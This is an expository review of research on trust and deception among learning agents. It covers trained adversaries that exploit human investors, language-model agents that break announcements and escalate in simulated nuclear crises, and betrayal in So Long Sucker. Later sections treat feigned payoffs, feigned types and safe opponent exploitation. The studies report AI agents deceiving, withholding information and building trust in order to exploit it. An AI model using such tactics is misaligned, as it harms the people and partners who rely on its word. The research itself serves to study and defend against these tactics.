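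More detailed records would help. Fraud confined to a seller's most expensive goods is hard to blame on bankruptcy, particularly if the same person opens a new account and repeats the pattern. But even repeated failures can be innocent. Salehi-Abari and White imagine an eBay seller who sells 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month while keeping a high rating. The seller may be including the faulty ones on purpose, or its factory may have a defect rate of 2 per cent. Salehi-Abari and White doubt that anyone can read a cooperative partner's intentions, so they try only to stop the partner from repeating a betrayal, not to prevent the first one.

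### A trained adversary in a trust game

In an experiment reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) chose the partner's goal themselves in a game that economists use to study trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends all 20 units and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each ends the round with 30.

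The researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers trained a small neural network on these games to predict how much a person would invest next. They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to play trustee against it. The adversary could practise on this simulated investor far more often than on real people.

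The researchers trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' totals equal after ten rounds. The first then played against 209 new people and the second against 155. The profit-seeking version earned significantly more than either the fair one or the random trustee, and the fair one produced the smallest gap between the players' totals.

The profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested about 4 units in an early round, it sent back up to 75 per cent of the tripled amount. A 75 per cent return left the investor with 25 units instead of 20, and the adversary with 3. If this persuaded the investor to send all 20 units later, the adversary could keep up to 60.

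The fair adversary also made large repayments early on. If an investor sends fewer than 5 units, the investor still has more than the trustee would have by keeping everything, so the trustee can't equalise the round. The fair adversary therefore encouraged larger investments first and used later repayments to even out the totals. An investor could not have told from a generous early repayment which of the two programs they were facing.

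*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* describes simulations in which the profit-seeking adversary took roughly 260 to 300 units over ten rounds, depending on its training settings. A trustee who returned half of everything would also earn 300 if the investor sent all 20 units every round. Exploitation therefore earned the adversary no more than complete mutual trust would have, but the investors it had learned from did not trust that completely. The adversary did slightly worse against real people than in simulation, perhaps because they came from a different group than the investors it had learned from.

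The experiment shows that a program can learn this strategy from ordinary records of how people respond to repayments, without anyone teaching it to build trust first. But each unit was worth only one cent, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their savings. They also had only ten rounds to notice the change and react.

Another of the experiments suggests that such an adversary depends on a good model of its target. Players repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary had to steer them towards one while giving both the same number of rewards. The 157 human players chose that square 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no influence. When an adversary trained on the same human data faced a Q-learner, the figure was only 55 per cent. An adversary trained on Q-learners reached 73 per cent against them, but only 58 per cent against Dezfouli and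 colleagues' model of human players.

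## Trust and betrayal among language-model agents

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to maximise its earnings, which led it to exploit investors. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers instead had ordinary language models play a game without training them for it. They recorded the models' announcements, private writing and actions. Such records show when a model's actions differ from its words, but it is harder to establish whether the model meant to mislead anyone, because its written reasoning may not be what led to its choice.

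### Signals and actions in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also stated what it intended to do, and this statement didn't have to be true. Each action had a number between −95 and 1,000 that the models couldn't see, and the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory.

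The table shows how Claude's actions compared with its signals.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the signal | Less aggressive than the signal | More aggressive than the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it when the crisis turned nuclear, much as Sobel's enemy tells the truth until a lie is valuable enough. He adds that Claude's opponents failed to adapt, although they could see the pattern in their records.

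Part of the pattern may come from how he measured it. In his overall figures, an action matches a signal if the two are within 50 points. Most of the options below 100 are ten points apart, while neighbouring options between 175 and 950 are at least 75 apart. If the table follows the same rule, Claude could be several steps off at the bottom of the scale and still match, but being one step off higher up the scale would count as a deviation. Sorting the turns by action also matters, because a very aggressive action leaves little room for an even more aggressive signal.

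The timing of the signals also makes deception less likely. According to Payne, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, next to the other's actual action. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead an opponent about the action it described, though it could affect what the opponent expected later. In the private statement that Payne quotes as Claude's acknowledgement of the strategy, Claude didn't mention its signals. It wrote that it was going well beyond the action it expected from its opponent because its military position was catastrophic.

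Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and two of six when there was one. But since territory went to the bolder side, Claude might have won as often by announcing its escalations truthfully.

### A strike after long restraint

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Payne describes a game against Gemini with a 20-turn limit. In his account, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often threatening more than it did. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Before turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it signalled, and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and the game ended on that turn.

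Gemini clearly misjudged its opponent, but it's less clear that GPT-5.2 meant to mislead it. GPT-5.2's final choice matched its signal for that turn, so it didn't break its word. In the private reasoning that Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing territory with one turn left and expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks. It didn't mention taking advantage of its reputation. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" that reputation, but allows that the effect may have been unintentional.

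An unplanned attack is as dangerous to the opponent as a planned one. Claude made a similar mistake in another game. On turn 11 of 12, it held nearly four of the five points of territory it needed to win. GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

With only 21 games, a few unusual results can change the overall results. Payne also notes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it. The instructions in the game against Gemini warned both sides that defeat would destroy their political system. In another deadline scenario, the instructions said that success required decisive nuclear action. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these statements as much as to the time limit.

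Any nuclear-level action in the simulation also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. One such accident turned GPT-5.2's tactical campaign against Gemini into an all-out nuclear attack, three steps above what it had chosen. It isn't clear whether the smaller attack would also have ended the game.

### A game that requires betrayal

The game theorist John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker in 1950 as a four-player game in which nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. A model's betrayals in this game are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could also succeed by cooperating.

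Four models played the game 162 times in an informal experiment in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to look after other players' chips in an "alliance bank", then kept them. It won 9 per cent of the short games and 90 per cent of the long ones, but its opponents were weaker models, so it may simply have played better. Against three copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank and instead proposed taking turns. If this result holds up, a model's good behaviour towards its equals is weak evidence of how it will treat an agent it can outwit.

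### Planned and unplanned deviations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to distinguish planned lies from changes of mind. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan of what it would announce and do, made a public announcement, and then chose its action. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it saw those ratings again before the next round.

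One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each scores 3 points if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, each person scores 3.8 points more by choosing the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The table shows the results when all five agents ran the same model.

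| Model | Announcements broken | Average score | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 2.00 | 2.58 |

The GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often, with opposite results. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents did the reverse, which benefited everyone. Claude's agents all broke their announcements in the first round, then mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They were more honest than the Llama agents but no more cooperative than the GPT-5.2 agents, so a count of broken announcements is a poor measure of betrayal.

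In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 per cent of the deviations were already in their private plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must give up a small reward to save the group from a large loss, the figure for GPT-5.2 was only 4.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues call these rates self-reported, since a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The procedure may also have encouraged planned deviations, because each model had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and it saw its plan again before announcing and before acting.

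The models mostly became more reliable over the rounds, whereas models that were building trust in order to betray it should have kept their word at first and broken it later. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round and 8 per cent in the last. Their average trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19, and their scores from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. Only GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma clearly became less reliable. It broke 10 per cent of its announcements at first and between 31 and 38 per cent from the fourth round on, but few of those deviations were planned.

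However, ten rounds may be too few for a long deception, and the models weren't told when the game would end, so they couldn't plan a betrayal for the final round. Weis and colleagues' networks learned to extort an in-context learner only by training against it over many games.

### Broken promises that go unmentioned

The same group reached a seemingly different conclusion in single-round games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave each of nine models a promise it had supposedly made, along with the other players' promises, and asked what it would do. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases on average. Another model then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and judged that most of the nine models usually hadn't acknowledged the deviation.

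*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* concludes that the main problem is models pursuing points without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. But the instructions asked only for brief reasoning, and a model can take a promise into account without mentioning it. The researchers had also written the promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own commitments. Many of the broken promises did no harm. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without hurting the group, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.4 per cent when its gain came at the group's expense.

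The two studies are easier to reconcile if the amount of planning researchers find depends on what they ask the agents to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, using GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where agents gathered resources and could write to each other freely. The instructions didn't mention deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals still sent deceptive messages 28.65 per cent of the time, compared with 21.65 per cent for competing agents. However, among the aligned agents, rounds with unplanned deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by about four to one, while the ratio was reversed among the competing agents.

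When agents planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information instead of lying, so between 61 and 93 per cent of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. An agent that judges its partner only by whether the partner's statements are true would miss this. Fabrications became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. As in Payne's deadline games, the agents' earlier behaviour did not reliably predict what they would do under pressure.

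### Who gets taken in

*When Agents Lie* also reports diner's dilemma games in which one agent ran a different model from the other four. When a single Llama agent announced its intention first, it averaged 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. Its scores were slightly lower when it announced last, after hearing the others' intentions.

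The paper's explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk, which carries no penalty and binds nobody. This could partly explain the results for GPT-5.2, which broke 79 per cent of its announcements in those games, but it doesn't fit Claude, which broke only 14 per cent.

The agents' orders can be worked out from the scores. The Claude agents must have ordered the expensive dish nearly every time, and since they mostly kept their word, they must usually have announced it. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about 52 per cent of rounds with them, compared with only about 31 per cent with the GPT-5.2 agents, who lied far more. Llama therefore lost most to the agents that were most open about their plans, so its losses look more like a failure to respond to a clear warning than a result of deception.

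Llama wasn't always the loser, either. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, they averaged 4.38 points, 2.85 more than the others.

Llama's trust ratings also predicted its behaviour poorly. Its average rating of the GPT-5.2 agents was at most 2 out of 5 in both halves of the game, yet it kept cooperating in nearly a third of rounds. It came to rate the Claude agents at 3.27, presumably because they did what they announced, even though they were taking advantage of it.

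Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch when they set out to create trust. They had pairs of agents make small talk for three exchanges, gave them a scripted friendly conversation, or instructed one agent to regard the other as a trusted colleague. They then measured trust with investment games, an 18-question survey designed for human couples, and tests of how easily one agent could change the other's mind. The agents in each pair ran the same model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3.

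After small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini reported trusting their partner much more, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. But the correlation between the survey answers and the other two measures ranged from small to strongly negative, so asking an agent whether it trusts its partner is an unreliable way to tell how vulnerable it is to manipulation.

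Three exchanges of small talk contain almost no evidence of reliability, so this is a very high upgrade speed. It is also easy to exploit, because a pretender can make friendly conversation with almost no effort. However, Buyl and colleagues didn't have the partner later betray the agent, so their experiment doesn't measure how much a manipulator could gain. The models were already old by 2026, and newer ones may be less swayed by friendliness.

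Trust between language models can also fail to form. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. All six consistently defected in single-round games. Repeating the games could make them cooperate, but that cooperation deteriorated drastically when co-players varied. Tewolde and colleagues measured whether cooperation lasted, not whether agents kept their promises, so the decline can't be attributed to betrayal.

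Two other arrangements worked better. In one, players could sign contracts that set payments between them based on what they did. In the other, they could let a mediator choose their moves under a plan that everyone knew in advance. Both reduce how much an agent has to rely on its own judgement of its partner.

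## Deceiving an agent that models its opponent

Without a contract or a mediator, an agent has to judge its partner by the partner's actions. The learners in the bait-and-switch section did this by counting those actions. Richer opponent models also include the partner's goals, its type, or which of several known strategies it is following.

Such models can learn quickly. Suppose an agent knows of two equally common types of partner. Reliable ones cooperate in nine rounds out of ten and unreliable ones in three out of ten. After three cooperative rounds, the odds are 27 to 1 that the partner is reliable. The agent may then change its whole policy, including in situations where it has never seen this partner act, so a partner pretending to be reliable can gain all of that trust by cooperating three times.

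*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a standard model in which the agent starts with beliefs spread over every possible mixture of actions. With the usual starting beliefs, applying Bayes' rule amounts to counting the partner's actions and best-responding to their frequencies. The agent that considers only two types of partner learns faster because it has ruled out almost every other type in advance, including one who cooperates for three rounds and then stops.

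### Getting taught and exploited

An agent that exploits a weakness in its partner's play usually has to depart from its own safest strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation. If the partner showed the weakness on purpose, it has taught the agent to make a mistake. Poker researchers call this the "get taught and exploited" problem. They credit it to Sandholm (2007), who urged his field in *Perspectives on multiagent learning* to treat learning itself as strategic in most games between self-interested players.

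In poker, an opponent might start by playing very conservatively and turn aggressive once the agent has adjusted. Ganzfried and Sun point out that the opponent need not have planned this from the start. A player who has had bad cards for an hour may notice how cautious they look and only then decide to bluff.

Being predictable is a different weakness from being teachable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the agent plays the best response to the frequencies of its partner's past moves, and the partner knows this. After the partner plays rock once, the agent plays paper, so the partner plays scissors. The agent's best reply to one rock and one scissors is rock, so the partner plays paper. Blum and Dutz include this kind of agent among those that an opponent can beat in nearly every round. The partner only needs to work out the agent's next move, so it never has to lose a round to set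 up a later win.

A partner gains much less by teaching the same agent. If the partner plays rock 100 times, the agent answers with paper and wins nearly all of those rounds. The partner then switches to scissors, and the agent keeps playing paper until it has seen about half as many scissors as rocks. The partner has lost about 100 rounds to win 50. It comes out ahead only if the later rounds are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones, much as rising stakes made honesty worthwhile for Sobel's enemy.

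If an agent starts cautiously, its partner may be able to mislead it without giving up any winnings. In a small poker game from Ganzfried and Sun, the partner holds a king or a jack with equal probability and the agent always holds a queen. Each puts $1 into the pot, and then the partner bets $10 or $1. The agent folds or calls, and if it calls, the higher card wins. The agent's safest strategy is to call every $1 bet and a quarter of the $10 bets, which limits the partner's winnings to an average of 75 cents a hand.

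Suppose the agent plays this way until it concludes that its partner bets $10 only with kings and $1 only with jacks. From then on, it folds to every $10 bet and calls every $1 bet. The table shows the partner's average earnings per hand before and after this change.

| Partner's betting | Against the cautious agent | Against the convinced agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 with kings, $1 with jacks | $0.75 | −$0.50 |
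| $10 with every card | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| $1 with kings, $10 with jacks | $0.00 | $1.50 |

The lesson in the top row costs the partner nothing, because the partner could not have earned more than 75 cents from the cautious agent anyway. Reversing the bets then earns the most, but the agent calls the $1 bets and soon sees kings where it expected jacks. If the partner instead bets $10 every time, the agent always folds and never sees a card. The only sign of a change is that $10 bets now come in every hand instead of half of them.

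How much this matters in practice depends on how well programs can exploit their opponents. In August 2025, Ganzfried judged in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling had so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a newer poker agent that uses the history of many hands to find its opponents' weaknesses. The agent made significant gains against hand-crafted opponents and remained competitive against players close to equilibrium. These results show that it can find real weaknesses, but not how it would respond to a feigned one. Other recent work, such as *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), focuses on measuring how much an exploitative strategy could lose.

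### Feigned payoffs

The poker partner has to drop its act to profit from it, but a partner can also gain from a pretence it never drops. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies security games, in which a defender chooses how often to guard each target and an attacker observes these frequencies before striking. Airports and coast guards have used models of this kind to schedule patrols. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can try different patrols and infer the attacker's payoffs from where it strikes.

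In their example, the defender has one guard and two targets, A and B, and loses 1 point if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 points from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from attacking a guarded target. Against an honest attacker, the defender does best by guarding A three quarters of the time. Attacking either target then gains the attacker 0.75 points on average, and the defender can make A the better choice by guarding it very slightly less.

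Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning phase as if A were worth only 1 point to it. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker then strikes A and earns 1.5 points on average, twice as much as before, while the defender's average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Striking A is consistent with the false payoffs and is also the attacker's best move under its real ones, so it gives up no points by keeping up the pretence. The defender could not distinguish this attacker from one that really had those payoffs, however long it kept observing.

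Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best pretence is one that leads the defender to play its safest strategy, which guarantees the defender its minimax value. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, the attacker can achieve this by pretending that the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever it gains, the defender loses. The defender could have computed its safest strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it ends up no better or worse off than if it had never tried to learn. The proof leaves out whatever both sides gain or lose during the learning phase and assumes that the attacker never stops pretending.

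The defender can counter this by committing in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will respond to each set of payoffs it might infer. In the example, it could guard B 49 per cent of the time instead of 50 whenever the targets seem equally attractive to the attacker. An attacker who really found them equally attractive would then strike B. An attacker who was only pretending would have to strike B too, to keep up the pretence, and would earn 0.51 points, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. The defender would lose almost nothing by adopting this rule if these were the only two possible kinds of attacker.

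A single adjustment isn't enough if the attacker can use other pretences. It could act as if A were worth 1.01 points, for instance, and still earn about 1.49. The defender therefore needs a policy that covers every type it might infer. For each attacker type, Gan and colleagues calculate the share of the defender's honest-case payoff that a policy preserves, and they judge the policy by the lowest share. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, under which every type of attacker does best by being honest. Finding such a policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games, so the method depends on the special structure of security games.

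They also propose a simpler rule for cases where the list of types is infinite or unknown. When the inferred payoffs make several targets equally attractive, the defender steers the attacker towards one of them at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt the defender less. A pretender can then no longer count on striking the target it wants. In the guard example, this reduces the pretender's reward from 1.5 points to 1, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

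When Gan and colleagues tested these policies on random games, ignoring manipulation usually lost the defender very little. When they always included a purely hostile attacker, one whose payoffs make the game zero-sum, among the possible types, a defender who took the inferred payoffs at face value did much worse, while the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. The danger therefore depends largely on which types the defender believes an attacker could be. But a defender can hardly rule out a purely hostile attacker. Both policies also require the defender to stick to its announced rule.

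Other results suggest that the incentive to pretend is widespread. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the player being studied can always compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs, even when it has infinitely many to choose from. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) proves that no player has an incentive to adopt a learning rule that ignores the other player's payoffs yet leads to equilibrium in every finite game. This is because a player could do better by teaching an opponent who used such a rule. The teacher can secure at least its Stackelberg value.

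A partner can also deceive by giving false payoffs to a program that plays on its behalf. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their payoffs into a no-regret learning program and let it play for them. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If both firms report their true costs, each earns a profit of 1/36. If one firm instead reports costs a quarter below its true costs, its program produces more and the rival's program learns to produce less. The deceptive firm's profit rises to 1/32, and the honest firm's falls to 1/64.

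The rival's program only responds to the extra output, so it has no opponent model to corrupt. The misinformed program plays exactly as it would for a firm with lower costs, so nothing in its behaviour reveals the pretence. But when both firms misinform their programs, each earns only 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

### Feigned types

An agent can avoid learning each partner from scratch by keeping a library of known strategies, with a good response stored for each. In Bayesian policy reuse, the agent works out how well each strategy explains what it has seen and plays the response stored for the most likely one. This works well if the partner's strategy is in the library. But a partner who knows the library can find the stored response that benefits them most and imitate the strategy that triggers it.

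Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated a deception of this kind in *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023) and described it more fully in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024). The players play 12 rounds of the ultimatum game, with 1 unit to split in each. The agent is the receiver, who accepts or rejects each offer, and its partner is the sender.

The naive receiver considers only two kinds of sender. Reactive senders start by offering nothing, raise their offer after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance. They come in two versions, which differ in how much they insist on keeping. Random senders offer every amount with equal probability and ignore the response. The receiver should reject a reactive sender's low offers to push them up, which takes about six rounds. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should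 accept any offer that meets its own minimum.

A scheming sender poses as a random one by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. A reactive sender would have offered nothing, so the receiver immediately concludes that the sender is random and stops bargaining. The schemer then makes the smallest acceptable offer in every remaining round.

The naive receiver does not revise its beliefs when a sender repeats the same low offer, though the repetition should look suspicious. It models the sender as random, and under that model ten identical low offers are exactly as likely as any other sequence of ten offers, just as ten sixes are as likely as any other particular sequence of rolls from a fair die. People suspect a die that keeps rolling sixes because they can imagine that someone loaded it, but the receiver's model doesn't include a deceptive sender, so the repetition can't count as evidence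 of one. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) therefore adds an alarm that compares what the agent observes with what it expected.

### Reasoning one step deeper

The schemer wins because only it models its opponent's reasoning. Alon and colleagues also simulated a suspicious receiver that reasons one step deeper than the schemer. It recognises the fake randomness and rejects low offers to pretend that its minimum is higher than it is. This gets it better offers from the more tight-fisted schemers. The schemer still comes out ahead, because the game favours whoever makes the offers, but by less than against the naive receiver.

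A sceptical agent can avoid being misled and still not learn the truth. Alon and colleagues' *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) describes a buyer who first walks to one of two fruits and eats it. A seller watches and then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for an apple and an orange add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. If the buyer walks eight steps to the apple, a naive seller infers that the buyer values apples at 8 or more and charges just under 8 for one.

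Suppose the buyer values apples at 9 and oranges at 1. It could walk two steps to the orange instead of the apple, which leaves it 2 points worse off at first. If the naive seller then concludes that the buyer prefers oranges and asks only 4 for the apple, the buyer saves nearly 4 points on the second purchase.

A sceptical seller knows that buyers do this. When a buyer picks a fruit that is very close, the seller draws no conclusion and prices both fruits alike. It still infers a preference when a buyer walks a long way, because few buyers would do that for a fruit they didn't want. A buyer who reasons one step deeper can do little more to deceive it. But the sceptical seller, like the defender in the security game, has fallen back on what it could have done without watching, and it also learns nothing when an honest buyer picks a nearby fruit.

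Suspicion does more damage when the partner isn't scheming. In the ultimatum game, the suspicious receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a genuinely random sender, compared with two for the naive receiver, because it had to rule out a schemer first. It did worst against simple reactive senders. It considered only schemers and random senders, and a schemer would have opened with a higher offer, so it mistook reactive senders for random ones. It then accepted most of their low offers, so they had no reason to offer more.

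This error can last indefinitely, because the receiver's belief keeps it from rejecting offers, which would have shown it that the sender responds to pressure. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia, in which people read hostile intentions into innocent behaviour. They also found that suspicion depends on how much noise the agent expects. When all the simulated players acted more erratically, the suspicious receiver attributed random offers to a schemer's imprecision rather than to a deliberate trick.

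These receivers were small planning programs with fixed lists, so the simulations don't show how often current language models make either mistake. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that an agent that isn't tied to one depth of reasoning must decide whether to reason about another's mind, and how deeply, before it starts, and that this choice is part of the skill. An agent could remove both receivers' blind spots by putting simple partners and schemers on its list. But a good schemer behaves like one of the simple partners until it has what it wants, so the longer list takes away some of the speed that made the opponent model useful.

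## Using an opponent model without depending on it

Robust opponent modelling lets an agent gain when its model of the partner is right and lose little when the model is wrong, whether the agent made a mistake or the partner deliberately misled it. The agent starts from a safe strategy, which guarantees its minimax value, and moves some way towards the best response to its model. Methods differ mainly in how far they let the agent move.

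The further the agent moves from its minimax strategy, the more it can lose. Its exposure is the gap between its minimax value and its average payoff against the most damaging partner possible. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if its exposure is at most a chosen amount ε.

In matching pennies, an agent can profit from predicting its partner's move only by risking an equal loss. Suppose the agent predicts heads, follows the prediction with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. On average, it gains λ points if its partner plays heads and loses λ points if its partner plays tails. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that no strategy can improve on this trade-off. Other games, including poker, allow a better one.

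### Assuming the model is partly right

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its partner follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most, then plays its best strategy against that mixture. The result ranges from the safe strategy when *p* is 0 to the full best response when *p* is 1.

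The small poker game from the previous section shows the options between relying fully on an opponent model and ignoring it. The agent holds a queen and thinks its partner bets $10 only with kings and $1 only with jacks. It calls every $1 bet and has to decide how many $10 bets to call.

| Share of $10 bets the agent calls | Agent's average if the model is right | Agent's average in the worst case |
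|---|---|---|
| One quarter (safe) | −$0.75 | −$0.75 |
| One tenth | $0.00 | −$0.90 |
| None (best response) | $0.50 | −$1.50 |

If the agent cuts its calls from a quarter to a tenth, it gains 75 cents a hand when the model is right and adds only 15 cents to its worst-case loss. Giving up the remaining calls gains another 50 cents but adds 60 cents to the worst-case loss. The agent should therefore leave the safe strategy once *p* exceeds one sixth, but stop calling altogether only when *p* exceeds six elevenths.

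Johanson and colleagues prove that no other strategy with the same exposure earns more against the model. If the exposure is ε, the agent's expected payoff against the mixture is

*p* × (payoff against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (minimax value − ε)

Another strategy with no more exposure does at least as well on the second term. If it also earned more against the model, it would be better overall, and the agent would have chosen it. Varying *p* therefore traces the best available curve of gain against exposure.

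They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against several poker programs, after watching each target play up to 5 million hands. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, folding every hand loses 750. A60 and A80 were failed experiments with serious weaknesses, while PsOpti4 and S1399 played close to equilibrium. The researchers chose *p* to keep the exposure of each restricted response near 100.

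| Target | Type of response | Against its target | Worst result against another program | Average over all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| A60 | Restricted | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | Best response | 1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| A80 | Restricted | 293 | −29 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted | 85 | −23 | 43 |
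| S1399 | Best response | 118 | −109 | −11 |
| S1399 | Restricted | 112 | −24 | 58 |

The best response to A60 lost almost as much against A80 as it would have by folding every hand, although A80 was a weak program. The restricted responses gave up most of the profit from the weakest targets but almost none of the profit from S1399. A program that ignored its opponent and played near equilibrium averaged 56 and lost to none of the others. The restricted responses to A80 and PsOpti4 did slightly worse than that overall.

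Hedging helped more when the agent had to choose among several models. Johanson and colleagues gave one player four best responses and another player four restricted responses. Each player used the UCB1 rule to choose among its responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs that neither player had prepared for, the player with restricted responses did better than the near-equilibrium program did, and the player with best responses did poorly.

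Ganzfried and Sun consider the restricted Nash response too conservative because it assumes that a partner who departs from the model will do so in the most harmful way. They prefer to test the agent against partners who differ slightly from the model, and they show that small errors in the model change the agent's payoff only slightly. Their objection is reasonable if the errors come from noise, but a partner who deliberately led the agent to form this model intends to depart far from it in a way that harms the agent.

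The agent also faces this exposure in every hand, so a fixed *p* limits the rate of loss but not the total. For example, an agent that keeps using a planted model with an exposure of 100 could lose 100 small bets over 1,000 hands.

### Risking only winnings

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) let the partner's mistakes determine how much the agent may risk. They call a partner's strategy a gift if it gives the agent more than its minimax value even while the agent plays safe. The agent keeps a running total of what it has won from gifts, and this total limits how much it can risk in the next round.

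Jeary and Turrini (2023) set out the rule in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The account starts at zero, and after each round the agent adds its expected payoff and subtracts its minimax value. The expected payoff depends on the partner's actual move and the probabilities the agent used to choose its own move, so luck in the agent's draw doesn't affect the account.

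In an invented variant of matching pennies, the partner has a third option, fumbling, which gives the agent half a point whatever the agent plays. The agent's minimax value is still 0, and its model predicts heads throughout.

| Round | Account before | Agent's chance of playing heads | Partner | Agent's expected payoff | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Fumbles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
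| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | Heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | Tails | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | Tails | 0 | 0 |

The partner baited the agent for three rounds and exploited it for two, but made no net gain. The account always equals the agent's expected winnings above its minimax value so far. Since the agent never risks more than the account holds, a bad round can empty the account but can't push it below zero. The agent therefore keeps its minimax guarantee over any number of rounds, even against a partner who knows the rule. In a zero-sum game, such a partner can win back no more than it gave away in earlier rounds.

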